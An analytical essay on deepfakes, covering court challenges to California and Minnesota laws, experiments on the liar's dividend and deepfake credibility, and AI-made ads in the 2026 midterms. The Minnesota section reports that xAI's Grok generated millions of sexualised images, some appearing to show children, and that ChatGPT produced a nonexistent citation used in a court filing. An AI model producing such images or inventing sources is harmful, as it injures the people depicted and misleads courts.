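On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris voice describes her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X without the label, and California governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal. When Newsom signed AB 2839 and a companion law, AB 2655, on 17 September, Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and X later brought their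 own challenges.

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election. Judge John Mendez struck it down on 5 August 2025, ruling that Section 230 overrides it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Citron had asked Congress to amend Section 230, but her amendment might not have saved the law, since it would have preserved immunity for platforms that took reasonable steps.

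Judge Mendez ruled on the First Amendment challenge to AB 2839 on 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The law allowed suits over "materially deceptive" media that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election's result. Mendez held that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because a deepfake that flattered a candidate remained legal. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny unless it fell within a long-established exception to free speech protection.

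California argued that AB 2839 resembled defamation and fraud law. Mendez disagreed, because defamation requires more than a likelihood of harm, and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. The law also let anyone who received a deepfake sue, which in his view allowed almost any person to act as a "censorship czar". He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but found that it had less restrictive ways to protect them. It could limit the law to lies about when and where to vote or to falsehoods that actually intimidate or obstruct voters, or let only injured candidates sue.

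AB 730, the 2019 law, already contained the last of these limits. Its successor was broader in almost every respect, so the ruling leaves room for a law like AB 730, although no court has approved one.

Mendez also suggested fact-checking and public education. The plaintiffs' expert had pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of X correct one another's posts, and to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. This reasoning leaves out the liar's dividend. Public education may restrict less speech than a ban, but it may also help a dishonest candidate dismiss a real recording as fake.

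California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. The plaintiffs answered in March 2026, and the free-speech groups FIRE and TechFreedom supported them in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). Until the Ninth Circuit rules, the decision is one trial judge's view and does not bind other courts.

### Minnesota's cases

Minnesota's election deepfake law remains in force, although no court has ruled it constitutional. Kohls sued there too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. The federal trial court refused to suspend the law in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

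The statute covers only a video so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. The judges held that a video labelled as parody does not meet that test, so Kohls faced no threat and had no standing to sue. Franson, who had voted for the law, did have standing because she had shared the video without a label. But the court refused her an injunction because she had waited sixteen months to sue, and it declined to discuss the merits.

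The same video can therefore be lawful on Kohls's page and arguably criminal on Franson's. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) pointed out in its request for a rehearing that "parody" appears only in the video's title. This is a fair objection, since a clip can easily lose its title when other people repost it. The court refused a rehearing. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a similar one brought by X.

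The court has not ruled on the merits of X's case either. In July 2025 the judge paused X's constitutional claims and let only its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December she denied X an early judgment because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

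In defending the law, the state submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes from one of its experts, Jeff Hancock. The trial court threw out the declaration, which cited a nonexistent article generated by ChatGPT.

In May 2026 Minnesota passed another law, by 197 votes to 1, against AI products that generate nude images of real people. The law targets the maker of the tool rather than its user, which goes beyond anything Chesney and Citron proposed. The state considers Grok to be covered by the law. By one estimate, Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. A federal court refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September.

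*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's reasons: the harm was undisputed, the public interest lay "steeply in favor of the State", and xAI had waited almost three months to sue. Delay counted heavily, as it had with Franson. The ban's constitutionality remains undecided. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudify apps but considers the law far too broad. A commentator on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger position than California because its ban concerns intimate images rather than political speech.

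### Why the subject matters so much

If a man puts a former girlfriend's face into a sex video and sends it to the school where she teaches, the video, like Kohls's, shows a woman doing something she never did. Under *Alvarez*, a court cannot decide either case on falsity alone, so it has to ask what harm the law prevents.

A teacher depicted in a sexual deepfake may lose her job, and the law has long let people sue over damage to their reputation and privacy. This is the kind of injury the plurality in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) required to restrict false speech. The concurring justices would weigh the cost to free speech, which is small because the video contributes nothing to public debate. The dissenters would see no legitimate purpose in the video. Responding publicly would not help her much, since every denial draws attention to it.

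Kohls's video might have lost Harris votes, but so does any effective criticism, and a state cannot treat lost votes as an injury without endangering political argument. Few viewers are likely to believe that she called herself a diversity hire, and she had a national campaign through which she could respond.

The contrast is less clear if the man labels his video a fake. The teacher is still humiliated although nobody is deceived, so a ban must be justified by privacy or dignity rather than by the harm of deception. California's AB 602 covers the labelled video, but the federal crime may not, depending on whether a court treats the label as part of the image. The top courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images, but those images expose something true about the victim, and judges will have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to fabricated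 ones.

The lead plaintiffs in the election cases were satirists, so no judge has yet ruled on a realistic, unlabelled deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe, released the night before a vote. Chesney and Citron thought that a ban on impersonating candidates might survive, and Citron told Congress that the First Amendment would probably allow prosecutions for harmful impersonation, with parody exempt. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, supporting California, also compared AB 2839 to impersonation laws, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

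Chesney and Citron were right to doubt that laws against election lies would survive in court, and their reading of *Alvarez* explains most of the difference in how courts have treated sexual and election deepfake laws. They were less prepared for the legal problems with mandatory labels. They had thought a disclosure rule for campaigns might be permissible, but Mendez held that forcing a satirist to add California's disclaimer would "kill the joke". A rule limited to paid advertisements by candidates might fare better, but it would not cover Kohls, Musk or Franson, none of whom was running an advertisement for a campaign.

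## Critics who said the threat was overstated, and the evidence since

Judges have asked whether election deepfake laws restrict too much speech. Other critics doubted that political deepfakes were dangerous enough to need new laws. From the start, Chesney and Citron had promised no complete remedy, given law a modest role, and written that deepfakes were already hurting individuals, so these critics mostly disputed the forecast of public harm.

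Some critics said the threat was overstated because deepfakes in 2019 and 2020 were costly and poor in quality. Much of that criticism is now outdated because the software has improved. Other critics based their argument on how people form beliefs, a question that better software does not settle.

### Society has adapted before

Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a research organisation that favours free markets and limited government, submitted a statement to the House Intelligence Committee for its June 2019 hearing. He based his argument on the history of Photoshop. In 1990, the year the first commercial version came out, *Newsweek* warned that altered photographs would damage public debate and trust in the media. Westling thought society had coped without major legislation. People laughed at clumsy edits, *Time* faced a scandal for darkening its cover photograph of O.J. Simpson,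 and news organisations adopted codes of ethics. The *Los Angeles Times* fired a war photographer for merging two pictures.

Westling expected the public to adjust to fake video too. The forged picture of Emma González, Chesney and Citron's opening example, drew about 5,000 likes and shares before journalists debunked it, while one tweet exposing it drew more than 350,000. Westling wanted Congress to speed up the adjustment by educating the public, and he conceded that fakes would do harm in the meantime.

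One of Westling's premises was that many deepfakes contained mistakes obvious to the naked eye. This was fair in 2019, when Henry Ajder of Deeptrace, which develops deepfake detection, told Fortune (2019) that most deepfakes could not fool most people. It is unreliable now that campaigns broadcast fabricated scenes that eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) calls "hyper-real". Westling's claim about psychology has held up better. He argued that people judge a clip by who shared it and whether it suits their views, so realism matters less than it seems to.

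The comparison with Photoshop has a weakness, because people who stopped trusting photographs could still turn to video. The philosopher Regina Rini calls recordings "epistemic backstops" for what people tell one another. If people come to doubt video too, they have less to check a claim against. Sorell (2022) disagrees with Rini in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, arguing that deepfakes are one source of misinformation among many and do not outweigh all other evidence.

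*Newsweek* had also predicted that China's leaders, who had tried to stop photographers from exposing their lies about the Beijing massacre, would not need to worry about photographers in the future. This prediction is close to what Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend 28 years later. Westling treated it as a false alarm. He proposed public education as a remedy, but Chesney and Citron feared that educating the public would make genuine recordings easier to deny.

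### Testing the liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno reported the first experiments on whether such denials work. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing.

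In four of the five experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, and others saw a false claim that the story was fake news or the video was a deepfake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician, in standard deviations. Political psychologists conventionally treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

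| Version of the claim | Text, four studies combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.17 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opponents are to blame | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

In the first study, about 44% of those who read the story with no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim. The claims reduced opposition even among supporters of the other party.

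False claims that a real video was fake, the case Chesney and Citron had in mind, mostly failed in the experiments. On this evidence, the corrupt official in their example would gain little by calling the video a deepfake. The one exception came just after the 2022 midterms, when only 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. This fits the prediction that awareness of deepfakes helps liars. But partisan feeling may also have been stronger after an election, and the two samples came from different survey platforms. The experiments cannot separate these explanations.

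In the remaining study, claiming misinformation earned more support than apologizing, but its lead over a plain denial was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars may have gained just as much in the past. That possibility weakens the argument that technology has given them a new excuse. However, the experiments ended before most people had access to powerful image and video generators, so the results for video may be out of date.

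Correcting a particular lie seems to help. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support* describes a further experiment in which fact-checking could eliminate the liar's gain. This supports Westling's faith in journalists more than his faith in general education, because people can learn which recording is genuine from a fact-check but not from a general warning.

An experiment with a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump suggests how such doubt arises. Some participants saw the full video, which reveals the deception, and others saw versions edited to hide it. According to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, the edited versions were no more likely to convince people that Obama had said the words, but they left many more people unsure whether the video was real.

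### Cheaper fakes

In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), Paris and Donovan argued that people had never needed machine learning to deceive others. They coined the term "cheap fake" and applied it to lookalikes and mislabelled footage as well as edited video. They concluded that deepfakes are not a new threat to democracy. They still considered manipulation harmful and warned that people with little say over what counts as evidence, including women and people of colour, would suffer most.

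In a July 2020 threat assessment for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, Tim Hwang gave reasons why propagandists might not use deepfakes. He argued that detection software could largely contain crude deepfakes. He considered custom-made ones the greater long-term threat, but they required time to train a model and enough data on the target, and their makers had to avoid being identified.

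Chesney and Citron had answered an earlier version of this argument in May, in *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, written with Farid, the image forensics specialist they had cited in 2018 (Chesney, Citron and Farid, 2020). They wrote that decades of fighting spam and computer viruses had shown how hard defence is. They thought platform bans would come too late, since a post does most of its damage within hours. They accepted that cheapfakes were "profoundly effective", but reasoned that if the slowed-down Pelosi video could spread so far after *The Washington Post* had debunked it, a more believable fake would do more harm. Neither Chesney nor Citron appears to have revised this judgement since.

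Chesney and Citron had good reason to distrust detection. According to Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails*, researchers noticed that people in deepfakes blinked irregularly, but within a few months new deepfakes no longer had this flaw.

Hwang's points about time and data have also weakened. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) described an online service that needed 250 photographs and two days to make one video. Grok has since produced millions of sexualised images. Avoiding identification still matters to a foreign intelligence service, but much less to a domestic campaign that openly pays for its advertisements.

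The falling cost of making deepfakes does not show that they persuade better than cheapfakes. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) describes a video from the Israel-Hamas war in which false captions on 2020 footage of Kim Jong-un made him seem to blame Joe Biden for the conflict. A deepfake of Kim would be easy to make today, but it might not convince any more people than the captions did.

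Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether political deepfakes deceive people more than other fake media do. In autumn 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people a news feed like Facebook's. Some feeds contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

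This result is the strongest evidence against Chesney and Citron's inference from the Pelosi video. Still, each kind of fake deceived about two people in five, so a deepfake that is no more deceptive than text can still do harm. The researchers worked with a professional actor and technology companies but were limited to the tools of 2020, so their result does not rule out a larger effect from current tools.

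In a second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. They did best with the most sensational fake, in which Trump resigned. Some 89% recognised it, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an ordinary point about her opponent's tax plan. A forger might therefore fool more people with a dull fake, though a dull fake can do only limited damage.

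People also rejected genuine clips that their politics disposed them to doubt. Half of the Republicans believed a real recording of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, but only 20% of Democrats did. Nobody had told them that this clip was fake. A politician who calls a real clip fake already has supporters who are inclined to agree, even though such claims had little effect in most of the video tests by Schiff and colleagues.

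### Pornography and politics

The journalist Russell Brandom thought the alarm about propaganda had drawn attention away from the real victims. In The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem* (2019), he pointed out that Facebook and Twitter had exposed tens of thousands of fake accounts run by troll campaigns without finding any deepfake videos. The trolls had the money and motive to make deepfakes but preferred invented articles and misleading edits. Automated filters might catch a deepfake, and the trolls' audiences did not need convincing evidence. A false report that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump spread widely without any proof.

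Brandom wrote that the damage was happening "in pornography, not politics". He wanted a remedy aimed at individual harassers instead of Senator Sasse's bill, which he wrongly called a "blanket ban".

The counts published that September supported him. Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% were pornographic. Every person shown in the pornographic videos they analysed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. On the 14 YouTube channels they examined for non-pornographic deepfakes, only 12% of the people shown were politicians. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reported that Ajder's team also found no known case of a deepfake being used in a disinformation campaign.

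These figures describe what was on public websites, so they are weak evidence about private victims. Such a count could easily miss a video passed from phone to phone, like the one of Rana Ayyub, so actresses and singers are prominent in the figures partly because of where the researchers looked.

The same report describes a political crisis in Gabon that involved no deepfake. At the end of 2018, the government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had not been seen in public for months. He looked odd, and a politician and many social media users called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said that Bongo had suffered a severe stroke. The case supports the broader fear that awareness of deepfakes can discredit a genuine recording,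 although Bongo was not a liar trying to escape blame. A count of deepfakes would not capture this kind of harm.

Brandom's complaint applies more to Congress than to Chesney and Citron. Congress ordered a report on foreign deepfakes in 2019 but did not make sexual ones a federal crime until 2025. Chesney and Citron discussed both from the beginning, although their emphasis shifted. The subtitle of their February 2018 post listed national security first and privacy last, and *Deep Fakes* reversed that order five months later.

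Sexual deepfakes can also be political. Recorded Future (2024) found that they disproportionately target women in politics and the media and are likely to deter women from running for office. A count that puts each video in one category would classify a sexual deepfake attacking a female candidate only as pornography. Still, Brandom's concern about attention remains current. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* also warns that focusing on elections can divert people from generative AI's other harms.

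### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Deepfakes made "little more than a cameo" in the 2020 US campaign, according to a commentary quoted by CSET. Many people expected much worse in 2024. To test those fears, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by *WIRED*. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of them, as they reported in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

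Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, for each of the 39 deceptive cases in their review of election deepfakes. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheapfakes (media manipulated without AI) seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. They explicitly set aside sexual images and the liar's dividend, which they regard as real dangers, so their review does not assess Chesney and Citron's whole argument.

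The review has limits even for political lies. Journalists can collect only the fakes they notice, and a few hundred dollars is little to a campaign but may deter a teenager or a lone activist. According to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark*, dismissing AI's effect on the 2024 elections is as premature as predicting disaster was, because too little data is available.

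*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If so, political deepfakes could spread quickly wherever campaigns stopped fearing those consequences.

American campaigns seem to have feared deepfakes less in 2026. By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in that election cycle, most of which did not disclose it, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes *The New York Times* as saying that more than 80% of the ads came from Republican campaigns or allied committees. One showed a Senate candidate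 laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) also mentions defaced Bibles and upscale dinners.

Brandom had written that the technology "just isn't useful" for political deception, but these campaigns evidently found it useful. Chesney and Citron had not foreseen this use either. They had expected raw clips released too late for anyone to correct them, whereas the 2026 ads came largely from known political organisations, which ran them for weeks. No federal rule prohibited the ads, and most state laws on political deepfakes require only disclosure, as The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) points out. The counts do not measure how many ads broke such a law.

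These figures all predate the vote, and measure how many ads campaigns made and what they spent. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote ten days before the election that the effect was "yet to be seen". The closest experimental comparison is still the 2020 study by Barari and colleagues, in which the deepfake of Warren did not turn people against her significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did.
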